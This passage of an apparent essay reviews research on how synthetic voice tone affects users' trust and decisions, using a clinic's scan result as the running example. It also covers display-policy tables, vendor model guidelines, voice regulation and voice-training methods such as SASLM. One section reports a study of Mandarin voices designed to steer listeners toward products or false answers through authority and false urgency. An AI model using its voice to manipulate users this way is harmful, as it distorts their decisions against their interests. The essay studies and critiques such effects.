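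Some of the high-pitched recordings may also have risen in pitch at the end, which the researchers didn't control. Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021), in *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, give a reason to think this matters. They randomly altered the pitch, loudness and length of parts of made-up words and played 880 pairs to each of 20 French speakers, who chose the version that sounded more certain. In a separate session a week apart, the same people chose the one that sounded more dishonest. Comparing the chosen and rejected versions let that team reconstruct the pattern of sound behind each judgment without guessing it in advance.

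Listeners heard a falling pitch as both certain and honest, and the sound patterns for the two judgments were very similar. This is a problem for a company that wants its voice to admit doubt, because some patients might hear a rising, uncertain "clear" as evasive. In a further experiment, the researchers told listeners that a speaker might have a reason to deceive. Listeners still interpreted the sounds the same way when judging certainty, but they began to differ from one another when judging honesty.

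Average pitch is a less dependable cue. Low pitch sounded confident in the English recordings but was a poor predictor of the French listeners' choices. *Voice-Cloning Artificial-Intelligence Speakers Can Also Mimic Human-Specific Vocal Expression* (2023) recorded ten people making factual statements in Mandarin, and they raised their pitch to sound confident and lowered it to sound doubtful. All ten had experience in acting, public speaking or music and were performing on request, so the difference may be due to acting as much as to language. Still, a developer can't assume that lowering a voice's pitch will make it sound more confident in every language.

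Listeners also take into account why a speaker might be hesitating. In *Pardon my disfluency* (Kirkland, Gustafson and Székely, 2023), 20 people rated short synthetic lectures and instructions, and repeated words and "um"s made the speaker sound less confident. In a second experiment with 32 people, half heard the speaker apologize for being anxious. Without the apology, the average competence rating fell from 5.69 out of 7 for a fluent clip to 3.38 for the one with the most unusual repetitions. With the apology, it fell only from 5.13 to 4.81, which was not significant.

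The groups were small, but a similar effect seems likely with a voice assistant. Even if a developer made the assistant hesitate only when its answer was uncertain, a patient who blamed the hesitation on a bad connection would miss the warning.

The delay before an answer may also affect how confident it seems. HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* describes research in which people watched humans or AI systems make decisions and estimated how confident each one was. They took quick responses as a sign of confidence, even when that wasn't justified. A fast but weak model could therefore seem more confident than a slow, accurate one.

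Developers can change these cues by accident. In *Do AI Voices Learn Social Nuances?* (2025), Rabin, Elyoseph and colleagues prompted 22 commercial voices from Google and OpenAI to read the same 105-word passage in a polite, formal style and in a casual one. All 11 Google voices and 8 of the 11 OpenAI voices were significantly slower when prompted to be polite. Google's Charon voice averaged 48 seconds in the polite style and 33 in the casual one. That is a bigger change of pace than the one that made speech sound less confident in the "uh" experiment.

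A clinic that asks for a polite, formal voice might therefore get one that sounds less sure of its results. Or patients might attribute the slow pace to good manners, just as listeners attribute repetitions to anxiety. Rabin and colleagues measured only the length of the recordings and didn't play them to listeners, so either is possible.

### How well synthetic voices reproduce these cues

People often hesitate when they have to guess how to pronounce a name. Happisburgh, a village in Norfolk, is pronounced "Hayes-bruh", but a speech synthesizer will usually read the name without hesitating, even if it gets it wrong. This example comes from *Voice-Cloning Artificial-Intelligence Speakers Can Also Mimic Human-Specific Vocal Expression*, which tested whether synthetic voices can sound doubtful.

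The researchers used Huawei's voice assistant to make separate clones of each speaker's confident, neutral and doubtful voices. Across 2,700 recordings, the clones' acoustic patterns resembled those of the human speakers. Software trained on one kind of recording could identify the intended level of confidence in another kind more often than the one time in three expected by chance. But the researchers set the level of confidence by choosing which clone to use, so a doubtful clone would presumably sound doubtful even when stating a well-known fact.

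Emotions come through less clearly in synthetic speech than in human speech. The first experiment in Fan and Liu's *When Machines Speak with Feeling* used neutrally worded Mandarin sentences such as "The package will arrive today." Two trained speakers and a synthesizer, Seed-TTS, produced each sentence in a happy, sad, angry, frightened and neutral voice. Thirty-eight listeners identified the intended emotion in 79.8% of the human recordings and 72.7% of the synthetic ones. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

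The gap was larger for sadness, which listeners recognized 81.9% of the time in human speech and 69.9% of the time in synthetic speech. They recognized synthetic fear only 61.1% of the time. They rated the emotions as about equally intense in both kinds of speech, so the synthetic versions weren't just too weak. Listeners misidentified the intended emotion in more than a quarter of the synthetic recordings. A clinic that selects a sober voice for bad news should check which emotion patients hear in it.

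Human recordings also sounded much more natural, averaging about 5.5 out of 7 compared with 4.0. Naturalness was closely linked to tiny irregularities in pitch and loudness.

### Trusting, acting and telling right from wrong

Suppose a clinic replaces its AI system's flat voice with a confident one, and patients report trusting the system more. They may not act on that trust, and if they do, they may accept more correct answers, more incorrect ones, or both. A questionnaire measures only reported trust. To find out whether the confident voice helps patients, researchers have to know which answers are correct and compare how often patients accept correct and incorrect ones with each voice.

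The table gives an invented example with 100 answers, 80 of them right.

| Voice | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference in acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always flat | 60 of 80 (75%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 35 points |
| Always confident | 72 of 80 (90%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 10 points |
| Confident only when the model is likely to be right | 72 of 80 (90%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 60 points |

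The always-confident voice doubles the number of wrong answers that people accept. But it also raises the number of good decisions, counting both right answers accepted and wrong answers rejected, from 72 to 76, because the system is usually right and accepting almost everything therefore works fairly well. That might be an improvement for restaurant recommendations, but it probably isn't for scans, where missing a cancer is far worse than repeating a scan unnecessarily.

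### What people say about their trust

The largest of these experiments tested the effect of adding a voice to written replies. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), 2,165 American adults asked a simulated chatbot 20 prepared questions about health, careers, medications, travel and cooking. Some only read the replies, while others also heard a synthetic voice read them aloud. The replies began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

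Participants who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate, though the answers were the same. They didn't rate the system as more trustworthy overall, and the voice made no general difference to how risky they thought a mistake would be or whether they would check the answer elsewhere. So even in this one experiment, whether speech increased trust depends on how trust is measured.

The word "I" had a more limited effect. It raised accuracy ratings for answers about medications and lowered them for answers about careers. The researchers speculate that "I" may have made the medication answers sound like an expert's and the career answers sound like someone's opinion. Participants may also have stopped noticing the opening phrase, which was the same in every reply.

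The large number of participants makes the effect of speech on perceived accuracy fairly convincing, but everyone who heard a voice heard the same one, so the result doesn't show how tone matters. *Does Speech Prosody Shape Social Perception Equally for AI and Human Voices?* (2025) comes closer to testing tone. Forty Mandarin speakers rated 320 recordings of factual statements, spoken confidently or doubtfully by eight people and by clones of their voices.

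Listeners found the human voices more trustworthy than the clones on average, but sounding confident mattered about equally for both. When a voice sounded one standard deviation more confident, its trustworthiness rating was 0.97 points higher on a seven-point scale if it was human and 1.05 points higher if it was a clone. Part of this link may arise because the same listeners rated both qualities, and someone who liked a voice might have scored it highly on both.

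Human speakers who were faster, louder and more dominant also seemed more attractive and pleasant, but clones with the same qualities did not. Making an AI voice livelier may therefore not make users like it more.

Zhang (2023), in *How Emotional Expressiveness Affects Trust Formation in a Conversational Decision Support System*, found that neither expressive words nor an expressive voice significantly affected trust. In the study, 151 people looked for suitable housing with the help of a chatbot. The chatbot had two text versions and four voice versions, which varied in their use of words such as "wonderful" and in the pitch range of the voice. Trust didn't differ significantly between voice and text either.

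Zhang suggests that expressiveness might first increase trust and then reduce it when a voice becomes uncanny. That may be true, but the experiment averaged only about 25 people per version and could easily have missed a modest effect, which would also explain the null result.

### What people do after hearing the voice

Spoken forecasts led to riskier decisions but didn't increase trust in *Voicing Uncertainty* (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024). The researchers analyzed responses from 218 people, who each decided whether to salt the roads on 12 cold nights. Salting cost $1,000 of an imaginary budget, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $3,000. The best policy was to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least one in three, because not salting would then cost at least $1,000 on average.

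Some participants saw the forecast as a graph. Others saw the same curve without its temperature scale and either read a description or heard a synthetic voice read it. People who heard the forecast made fewer rational decisions. They took unjustified risks more often than expected and salted unnecessarily more often.

Listeners were nevertheless more confident in their decisions than people who read the description (85.5 versus 82.4 on a scale from 50 to 100). Trust ratings did not differ significantly, averaging 6.7 out of 10 for speech, 6.3 for text and 6.1 for the graph. A company that measured only trust would have missed that people's decisions were worse.

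An overconfident voice is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers had designed the speech to convey uncertainty. The voices slowed considerably and dropped slightly in pitch on phrases such as "could potentially". Participants also made similar decisions with all six voices, three labeled female and three male, although people who heard higher-pitched voices were slightly more confident in their decisions.

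The problem was therefore more likely memory than tone. Listeners had to remember the temperatures, while readers could look back at them, and only 12 participants wrote them down. An earlier experiment by the same group had found higher trust in spoken forecasts, though it used one voice and no picture. A patient could also struggle to remember a spoken scan result, even if the voice emphasized every warning properly.

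In an exploratory test of other accents, listeners gave lower trust ratings to information in Indian and Kenyan accents than to the same kind of information in British and American ones. If that result holds up, a developer's choice of voice affects how much users trust the information, regardless of its accuracy.

In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) kept the advice fixed and changed the voice. Eighty-one people read descriptions of symptoms in German and chose one of three diagnoses. They then heard a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers had written the recommendations in advance and presented them as coming from an AI. For half the cases, they used a human-like ElevenLabs voice with breaths and the occasional "ähm". For the rest, they used a deliberately flat, mechanical voice.

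Participants rated the human-like voice as more trustworthy, but they didn't follow its advice significantly more. Their response depended on whether the advice agreed with them. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the AI disagreed and in 1.2% when it agreed. Agreement raised their confidence by almost one point on a seven-point scale, while disagreement lowered it by only 0.09 points on average. A patient who already believes her scan is fine may become more sure of it after hearing any voice agree with her.

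The effect of agreement on confidence is unlikely to have differed between the voices by more than about a third of a point. The result for changed diagnoses is much less precise because hardly anyone changed their diagnosis after agreement, so the voices could still differ substantially.

The human-like voice contained the kind of filler that makes a speaker sound less sure, so the effects of its warmth and its hesitations may have canceled each other out. Participants rated the voices for competence and several other qualities, but not for confidence. The experiment shows that a voice can seem more trustworthy without having more influence, but it didn't compare a confident voice with an unsure one.

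People's beliefs about a speaker may matter more than the speaker's tone. In Fan and Liu's second experiment, 53 people heard short messages in angry, happy, neutral or sad voices. The researchers told about half of them that every speaker was human and the others that every speaker was an AI, though both groups heard a mix of human and AI voices.

People who thought they were hearing humans rated the speakers about 1.2 points higher for trust on a seven-point scale, and were about 15 points out of 100 more willing to follow their advice. Tone had no significant effect on willingness to follow advice, although listeners trusted angry speakers somewhat less. Each emotion came with its own scenario, such as criticism of a work project or a request for a donation, so this part of the experiment couldn't fully separate the effect of tone from that of the scenario.

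The label's effect is easier to interpret because both groups heard recordings from the same pool. It suggests that telling users they are talking to an AI makes them more cautious. But the label is the same for every answer, so it doesn't help them decide which answers to doubt.

The strongest evidence that tone can change behavior comes from *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers created female Mandarin voices to steer people toward particular products or false answers, using five approaches that included authority, friendliness and false urgency. In the main experiment, with 36 participants, an authoritative voice raised the share choosing the target from 22.7% to 77.3% in question-answering and from 2.9% to 61.7% in shopping.

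The researchers report the shopping result as an increase of more than 2,000%, a figure that is so high because hardly anyone chose the target to begin with. The increase of 59 percentage points is still very large. However, these were the most striking results from a small experiment with many combinations of voice, intensity and purpose, and results picked for being striking usually shrink when someone repeats the experiment.

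Other voices worked less consistently. Friendly and emotional tones often worked best at moderate strength, and exaggerated urgency could provoke resistance. People preferred an authoritative voice for factual questions and a more emotional one for shopping.

These results seem to conflict with those from the symptom checker, but the experiments used tone for different purposes. One compared a human-like voice with a mechanical one, while the other used voices designed to push people toward an answer. The symptom checker's users had also already committed to a diagnosis. Tone may have more influence when listeners have little other information, as in the virtual-reality experiment where a man recommended one of two identical-looking boxes.

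Participants in the Mandarin experiment often didn't notice the manipulation, but noticing might not have protected them. In *Voice Persuades* (2019), human speakers spoke louder and varied their volume more when trying to persuade with their voices. This made them sound more confident, and it persuaded listeners even when they recognized the attempt, because the speakers didn't seem any less sincere. A warning that a product's voice is designed to persuade may therefore protect listeners less than it appears to.

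### Can tone help people catch mistakes?

The Mandarin experiment shows that a voice can lead people to accept a false answer. Researchers would need to present true and false answers in the same voice to find out whether the voice also makes people worse at telling them apart. The symptom-checker experiment can't answer this question because the researchers, who weren't medical professionals, didn't judge whether any diagnosis was correct. *Believing Anthropomorphism* can't answer it either, because it asked people how accurate the answers seemed but didn't compare right answers with wrong ones.

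*Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of written answers, uses a better design. It randomly assigned hedged, neutral or confident wording to each answer, whether or not the answer contained an error, which separates the effect of sounding sure from the effect of being right. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper found that confident wording increases trust even in wrong answers.

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which written hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" made people less likely to rely on an AI's incorrect suggestions. A hesitant tone might have the same effect, but listeners can more easily mistake it for politeness, nerves or a slow connection.

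Experiments that assign tone at random show what happens when tone and accuracy are unrelated, but not how useful a truthful tone would be. Testing that requires a tone that varies with the model's actual confidence. The experiments on voice mostly used fixed scripts, actors or simulated chatbots, so there was often no model whose confidence could be measured.

A researcher could give three groups of patients the same real answers from a model. One group would hear a flat voice, another a voice whose firmness varied at random, and the third a voice that sounded firmer when the model was more likely to be right. If the third group rejected more wrong answers than the other two without rejecting more right ones, the tone would have helped. If all three groups did equally well, the developer could stop trying to make the voice expressive and put the model's doubts into words.

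### Emotional reliance over weeks of use

Many of these experiments were short. The road-salting survey took 18 minutes, and participants never learned whether the roads had frozen, so they could not discover that they were too confident. Someone who uses a voice assistant every day might learn to ignore its tone after a few confident mistakes, but might also grow attached to the voice.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied this kind of attachment in a four-week randomized trial published in 2025. The 981 participants used ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. The researchers also varied whether people talked about personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as difficulty cutting down.

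People who used a voice appeared less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users, especially those with the neutral voice. The trial therefore doesn't support a simple rule that a more expressive voice makes people more dependent or that a neutral one protects them.

Heavier users were lonelier and more dependent whichever version they had. The researchers assigned the version at random, but participants largely chose how much to use it, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more. People who trusted the chatbot more also tended to become more emotionally dependent on it, and again it is unclear which caused the other.

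Emotional dependence is different from relying on a system's answers. A person could miss a chatbot when it was unavailable but still check its health advice, or accept a wrong scan result from a system she felt nothing for. Because each version of ChatGPT also generated its own replies, the trial can't separate the effect of the voice from the effect of the words.

AI voices have changed since most of this research. The "uh" experiment used a modified version of Tacotron 2, a speech synthesizer from 2017, and the four-week trial ended before OpenAI released GPT‑Live. A newer voice that laughs and murmurs "mm-hm" might influence users more. Users might also get so used to it that they stop inferring anything from its tone.

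## Setting rules for what the voice or face may show

A display policy is a company's written set of rules for when its product may use displays such as a bright voice or a quick "mm-hm". It ties each display to a system state that someone can check, such as a booking that exists in the clinic's records. A company can set these rules even though it can't predict how every patient will interpret the displays.

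To write these rules, the clinic's developer first lists the states for which the product keeps evidence. She then asks what patients would take each sound, expression or symbol to mean, and allows it only in states where that meaning is true. Silence can also mislead, so some states require a display. For example, a patient who hears nothing after a failed booking may assume it went through.

| State | What verifies it | Allowed | Required | Barred |
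|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listening | Audio is reaching a model that processes the words | A quiet, neutral "mm-hm"; an attentive face | A sign that the microphone is on, even after a goodbye | Nods or sounds that suggest agreement |
| Work started | A logged request or tool call | "I'm checking that"; a thinking animation | A correction if the work stops | "Almost there"; a check mark |
| Work finished | A returned result or booking record | "You're booked"; a pleased tone if the news is good | Any conditions attached to the result | Confirmation of anything the record doesn't contain |
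| Failed or unconfirmed | An error, or no answer within a set time | A steady tone | What didn't happen, or isn't known, and what to do next | A cheerful tone; sounds of progress |
| Low confidence | A tested confidence measure, or a flag on the data | A slower pace; emphasis on the doubt | The doubt, in words | A firm or bright delivery; a smile |
| Grave news | A label from a clinician or a fixed rule | A gentle, unhurried voice | The next step, and a way to reach a person | Laughter, cheerful emoji, an alarmed voice |

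When several states apply at once, the safest rule is to bar anything that any of them bars and still show every required display. If the software can't determine which state it is in, it should use a plain voice and make no claim about progress.

Low confidence is the hardest state to define, because the developer has to choose a threshold. Suppose false reassurance about a medical scan does 20 times as much harm as unnecessary caution. If p is the probability that the answer is wrong, a reassuring tone has an expected harm of 20p and a cautious one has an expected harm of 1 − p. Caution is better when 20p > 1 − p, or when p is above 1/21 (about 4.8%). For a restaurant recommendation, the two mistakes might be equally bad, which would put the threshold at 50%. So if an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the model should sound cautious about the scan but may sound confident about the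 restaurant. The result depends on how accurately p is estimated.

### Applying the rules to the scan sentence

"The scan shows no clear sign of cancer, but the image is poor and should be repeated" falls under at least two rows. The work is finished, since a result has come back, and confidence is low. The clinic can tell that confidence is low from a flag on the poor image, without measuring the language model's confidence. It may also want to treat any result that mentions cancer as grave news.

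Together, these rows rule out a bright voice, a smile and a green check mark. They also rule out an alarmed voice, which might make the patient forget the instruction to come back, as the experiment with the worried oncologist suggests. The developer could tell the synthesizer to speak evenly and give the second half of the sentence as much weight as the first.

That instruction may not work. Synthesizers often fail to stress a word even when someone has marked it, and some faults are unrelated to the instructions. When OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT's Advanced Voice in June 2025, it warned in its *Model Release Notes* of "unexpected variations in tone and pitch".

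Changing the words is more reliable. The message could be, "You need another scan. The image was too poor to rule out cancer, although it showed no clear sign of it." A patient who takes in only the first sentence still knows to get another scan. Because the wording is fixed, the clinic can also approve a recording and play it. Any avatar's face should stay neutral, with idle smiles and nods turned off.

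### A tutor that listens without grading

The rule against sounds of agreement matters most when someone is working out an answer aloud. The fractions tutor in OpenAI's sample prompts listens mostly in silence. It occasionally says a quiet "mm-hm" at a natural pause, but its listening cues don't indicate whether the learner is right. It lets the learner finish before giving feedback.

Suppose a learner explains that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 because she added the top numbers and then the bottom ones. An encouraging sound after "I add the tops" could make her think her method is right before the tutor has said anything about it.

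OpenAI's sample fitness coach, by contrast, says "there you go" and "that's it" while the user describes a workout, and reacts with extra warmth when the user notices their own improvement. That seems reasonable, because the user is telling a story and there is no answer to get wrong. In the fractions lesson, the same phrases would signal that the student's answer was right.

The tutor's silences have to be neutral too. If it murmured after correct steps and went quiet after wrong ones, the learner would soon learn that silence meant a mistake. A developer could test for this by playing the tutor a correct and an incorrect explanation, with pauses in the same places, and checking that its sounds are equally frequent and equally warm. A neutral tutor gives the learner less encouragement along the way, but it can make up for this afterward by praising something specific, such as how clearly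 she set out her steps.

### How expressive should the voice be?

Within these limits, a company still has to decide how expressive its product should be. There is a good case for warmth, especially in a clinic, where a frightened patient may find it easier to ask a question if the voice sounds kind. Someone who can't read the screen depends on pauses and emphasis in place of headings and bold type, and a lively reading can be easier to follow than a monotone.

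The patients harmed are those whom the warmth wrongly reassures. In an invented example, 1,000 patients hear the scan sentence, and a bright voice makes 50 of them skip a repeat scan they would otherwise have had. If 2% of patients with such images have a tumor, about one of those 50 has a tumor that the repeat scan might have found. Few people would accept that harm in return for a call that may have been more pleasant for the other 950.

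The clinic may be able to keep much of the benefit by using warmth where it implies nothing about the result. The voice can be warm in the greeting and when offering to explain something again, and plain when reading the result. OpenAI's starter prompt for GPT‑Live similarly specifies a warm voice that is "not overly cheerful". The clinic would still need to test whether a friendly greeting makes patients expect good news.

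A neutral voice throughout is the easiest option to enforce. It removes changes of tone that patients might mistake for evidence, which is an advantage if those changes carry no reliable information. But it also removes the emphasis that helps people follow what is said, and patients may still read meaning into the neutral tone.

Tying the voice's tone to the text restores the emphasis. The voice can slow down at "should be repeated", and anyone with the transcript can check whether the delivery suits the words. But the voice will also read an overconfident sentence confidently.

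If the tone is to tell the patient something the words leave out, the developer has to tie it to a separate confidence signal. This approach could help patients the most, but its failures are probably also the most dangerous, because patients who have learned that statements made in a firm voice are usually right have less reason to question a wrong one. The system should also state its doubt in words, since listeners can misread hesitation.

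A clearly labeled expressive character suits some products better than any of these. One of OpenAI's sample prompts creates Pip, a forest sprite in a game, who turns small wins and losses into "absurd cosmic melodrama" about its own feelings. Most adult players will treat those feelings as part of the fiction. Babel and colleagues suggest that exercise coaches and children's learning tools might also justify a more human-like manner than the authors' usual standard allows. They cite research that casts doubt on whether a robot can be an effective tutor or companion if it is open about its lack of agency. They also raise the "Santa Claus AI" problem of when and how to tell a child that the friend who loved being read to is not a person.

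A label may not change how users treat a chatbot. Babel and colleagues cite an argument that users can keep applying human social norms to a chatbot even when they know what it is. A label also covers only the character's feelings, so if Pip squeals with delight because a purchase has gone through, there still has to be a payment record.

User control avoids some of this guesswork. ChatGPT's personalization settings let people adjust its warmth and use of emoji. Someone who has chosen a cheerful manner knows the cheerfulness comes from her own setting, so she is less likely to take it as a sign of what her scan showed. But she hasn't agreed to have an inconclusive result presented as good news, so the barred displays should stay barred whatever she chooses. OpenAI's sample prompt for a casual speaking style includes a sensible rule for this: "Keep every fact, qualification, and required question."

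For scan results, neither the user's settings nor a character's personality should affect how the sentence stating the result is delivered. The best starting point is a plain delivery tied to the text, with any doubt stated in words. A confidence signal is worth adding only after tests show that it helps patients reject wrong answers.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behavior. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) asks for voice responses that are "contextually emotive, as if they are spoken by a human", with prosody that signals an appropriate level of engagement.

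OpenAI's guidance on uncertainty is about wording. It asks the model to express doubt when this would or should influence what the user does, and to do so more explicitly when the stakes are high. It ranks a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one, and its examples of hedges are phrases such as "I think" and "I'm not sure". A voice that says these phrases brightly could hide much of the doubt they express.

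OpenAI gives the example of a user who feels sad and asks how the assistant is doing. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the assistant replies that cosmic rays have been flipping its bits and getting it down, because the assistant is pretending to have feelings. It also counts a blunt statement that the assistant has no feelings as a violation, which it considers unnatural and unempathetic. A sigh before the answer could also suggest that the assistant feels down, but it would not appear in the transcript.

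OpenAI's Model Spec distinguishes voice modes that use a separate speech synthesizer from those in which the model produces audio itself. Its rules about content apply to both, but its instructions about the nuances of audio apply only when the model produces the audio. With a separate synthesizer, the Spec therefore covers what the model writes and leaves the tone of voice to whoever builds the product. The rules on emotive delivery and uncertainty are also "guidelines", the lowest level of authority, which developers and users can override even implicitly.

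OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec in December 2025 and in August 2026, when it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Its summaries of those revisions list no change to the voice rules, so those rules probably still apply. OpenAI acknowledged in the October version that its models did not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution*, which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) wrote for the mainline, general-access Claude models. They note that some specialized models don't fully fit it. Its honesty standard rules out even white lies, such as claiming to love a gift Claude dislikes, according to a passage quoted in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, a commentary on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase. The commentary also includes an anecdote from the writer Patrick McKenzie, who said something like "See you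 later" and got the reply "I will be here when you return." He suspects the honesty standard was responsible. In OpenAI's Model Spec, by contrast, "talk to you soon!" is an acceptable goodbye.

Reading an inconclusive scan result to a patient in a cheerful voice is much like telling a white lie, because it comforts her with a false impression. But if a separate synthesizer set the tone, the sentence Claude wrote may have been entirely honest. Anthropic also wants to avoid Claude masking or suppressing any internal states it may have. A synthesizer with a fixed pleasant voice could mask such a state no matter what Claude wrote.

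Both documents set standards for models. They cover a voice model that generates its own speech, but not a separate speech synthesizer, a face animator or a timer that plays "Almost there". A company that wants those parts to meet the same standards has to write the standards into its display policy or supplier contracts.

### What the law covers

The EU AI Act treats disclosure and manipulation separately. Under Article 50, providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. On the Act's original timetable, this duty applied from August 2, 2026. A clinic's phone line could meet it by saying "I'm an AI assistant" at the start of the call, and could still read the scan result as brightly as before. If the voice adapts to emotions it infers from the patient's speech, the clinic will generally have to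 tell her that too, but Article 50 doesn't regulate the voice's tone.

Article 5 could apply to the tone itself. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if these materially distort people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A voice that a company had tuned to talk patients out of repeat scans might meet all these conditions. A poorly chosen cheerful voice would be a much harder case. The article covers effects as well as aims, but a regulator would still have to show that the voice was a deceptive technique and that it changed what patients did.

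Older EU consumer law may fit ordinary mismatches better. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a trader can mislead consumers with factually correct information if the overall presentation is deceptive. That seems to cover a true sentence spoken in a misleading voice, but the directive applies only to decisions about transactions, such as whether to pay for a treatment.

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures that address emotion more directly. They cover AI services that simulate human personality and interact emotionally with users through text, images, audio or video. Providers would have to tell users clearly that they are dealing with an AI, and could not use misleading information or "emotional traps" to induce unreasonable decisions. Because the definition includes audio and video, an AI companion's pleading voice or tearful face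 could fall under that prohibition. A clinic's booking line might not count as an emotional service. The wording in force may differ from the draft, so a company with users in China should check the current official text.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since January 1, 2026. As enacted, it covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations, and it exempts bots that businesses use only for customer service. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking a companion was human, the operator must give a clear notice that it is not. Operators also have duties to protect minors and to respond to users who express suicidal thoughts.

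A realistic voice matters under the notice requirement only because it might make the companion seem human. Once the operator has given the notice, the requirement doesn't stop the companion from sounding relieved, hurt or certain when nothing in the system supports that impression. California's general laws against deceptive business practices might still apply, especially if the company used the voice to sell something.

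## Training a voice to follow the model's meaning

A display policy can bar a bright voice from reading the scan result, but a speech synthesizer may not follow the instruction. Developers can also train the voice to take its tone from what the language model expresses. Several research groups published methods for this in 2026, and the resulting voices sound more appropriate. But most of these methods teach the voice to suit the user's mood or the conversation, so it can still sound confident about an uncertain scan result.

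### Labels, prompts and activations

The methods differ in how much of the language model's state they pass to the voice. An emotion label passes on the least. One label from a list of 20 carries at most about 4.3 bits (log₂ 20). The EMOVA model, for example, picks a label before it speaks and reads the reply in that style. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging What the Model Thinks and How It Speaks*, object that labels can't follow an intention that changes during the conversation.

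A style prompt can include more information, such as an instruction to slow down at "should be repeated", provided that whatever writes the prompt has access to the model's doubt. Some prompts describe the user instead. In *Sympatheia* (Dindar, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the prompt contains two numbers between −1 and 1 for how pleasant and how energetic the user's emotion is. Neither contains any information about whether the model's answer is right. A camera, a heart monitor or the user can supply the numbers. To teach the model to respond to them, the researchers generated 500 emotionally neutral questions and gave each one a spoken reply for each of 12 user emotions. In tests, the voice's pitch varied more when the target emotion was more energetic (a correlation of 0.46).

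A language model can pass the most information to a voice through its internal activations. *FreezeEmpath* (Hong, Zhou and Feng, 2026) gives a speech decoder both the words and the language model's hidden states, the activations from which it predicts each token. Hidden states can contain doubt that the words leave out, but whether the voice reveals it depends on the speech it learns to imitate. To make the training speech for FreezeEmpath, the researchers sorted written replies into categories such as excitement and comfort, and a synthesizer voiced each category by copying emotional recordings. The decoder therefore had access to any doubt in the hidden states, but the tone of its training speech came from the category of the text.

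### How SASLM gets a tone from hidden states

Wang and colleagues' Self-Aware Speech Language Model (SASLM) is the most detailed attempt to use those activations. It addresses the gap between what a speech model detects and how it speaks. A model may detect that a user is grieving and write a suitable reply, but still read it flatly because its hidden states developed for predicting text and aren't in a form the speech component can easily use.

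SASLM processes each token of a reply using these quantities:

- e is the token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token itself.
- h is the hidden state, which also reflects the conversation so far.
- z is the "expressive intent", a list of numbers that a small network computes from h, with some random noise.
- f is the embedding after z has rescaled and shifted it. The speech component works from f.
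- R is a representation of how the user's own speech sounded.

Capital letters stand for the whole reply, and Y is its speech. The ideal goal is to maximize:

I(F;Y|R) − β I(Z;E)

The first term measures how much the adjusted embeddings reveal about the speech when the user's speech is already known. The second, weighted by β, measures how much the intent overlaps with the words, which the speech component already has. The intent should therefore hold what the voice needs beyond the words, such as emphasis.

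Nobody can compute the second term directly. But Z depends on the words only through the hidden states H, so the data-processing inequality, which also limits what a separate synthesizer can reveal, gives I(Z;E) ≤ I(Z;H). The researchers penalize the larger quantity, using a version they can calculate, and maximize:

E[log p(Y|F,R)] − β D(q(Z|H) ‖ p(Z))

Here E[ ] means an average, and p(Y|F,R) is the probability that the speech component assigns to the training speech. The small network produces the distribution q(Z|H) from the hidden states, and p(Z) is a default distribution. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q(Z|H) departs from p(Z). Training penalizes every departure from the default, so the intent keeps only information that improves the prediction of the speech enough to outweigh the penalty. This is why the method is called an information bottleneck.

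The default also makes the tone change gradually. It sets each token's expected intent to 0.95 times the previous one, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The researchers raise β from 0 to 0.5 during training, so the network can learn to use the intent before the penalty takes full effect.

The bottleneck keeps whatever helps predict the training speech, and this matters for the scan sentence. If the training speech's tone doesn't vary with SASLM's own confidence, keeping information about that confidence doesn't help prediction, and the penalty favors dropping it. Although SASLM needs no emotion label when it speaks, much of its training speech came from a synthesizer following emotion instructions, so the tone had no direct link to whether SASLM would have been sure of the answer.

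### Three stages of training

In the first stage, SASLM learns to speak from about 2,000 hours of spoken instructions and replies. The researchers train only the speech component and the layer that computes and applies the intent. In the second stage, they also train the last layer of the language model, using about 800 hours of expressive speech, some of it from a dataset based on the video game Genshin Impact.

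The third stage has SASLM score its own speech:

1. It writes a reply and generates 32 spoken versions.
2. An ordinary synthesizer reads the same reply without the conversation, as a baseline.
3. SASLM writes down what the emotion, prosody and naturalness should be, then gives every version 0, 0.5 or 1 for each.
4. Any version with a word error rate above 20% scores zero.
5. The top-scoring versions that beat the baseline become preferred examples, and the lowest-scoring ones that fall below it become rejected examples.
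6. Training makes the preferred versions more likely and the rejected ones less likely, relative to the baseline.

If the baseline reading of the scan sentence scored 1.5, a version scoring 2.5 could become a preferred example. SASLM itself infers what tone the sentence calls for, so if it predicts cheerful reassurance, the bright reading gets the higher score.

### Results on EchoMind

Wang and colleagues tested SASLM on EchoMind, a set of spoken conversations that call for empathy. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the replies from 1 to 5. A separate measure compared the emotion in the voice with the emotion in the text.

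| System | Overall rating | Emotion match | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
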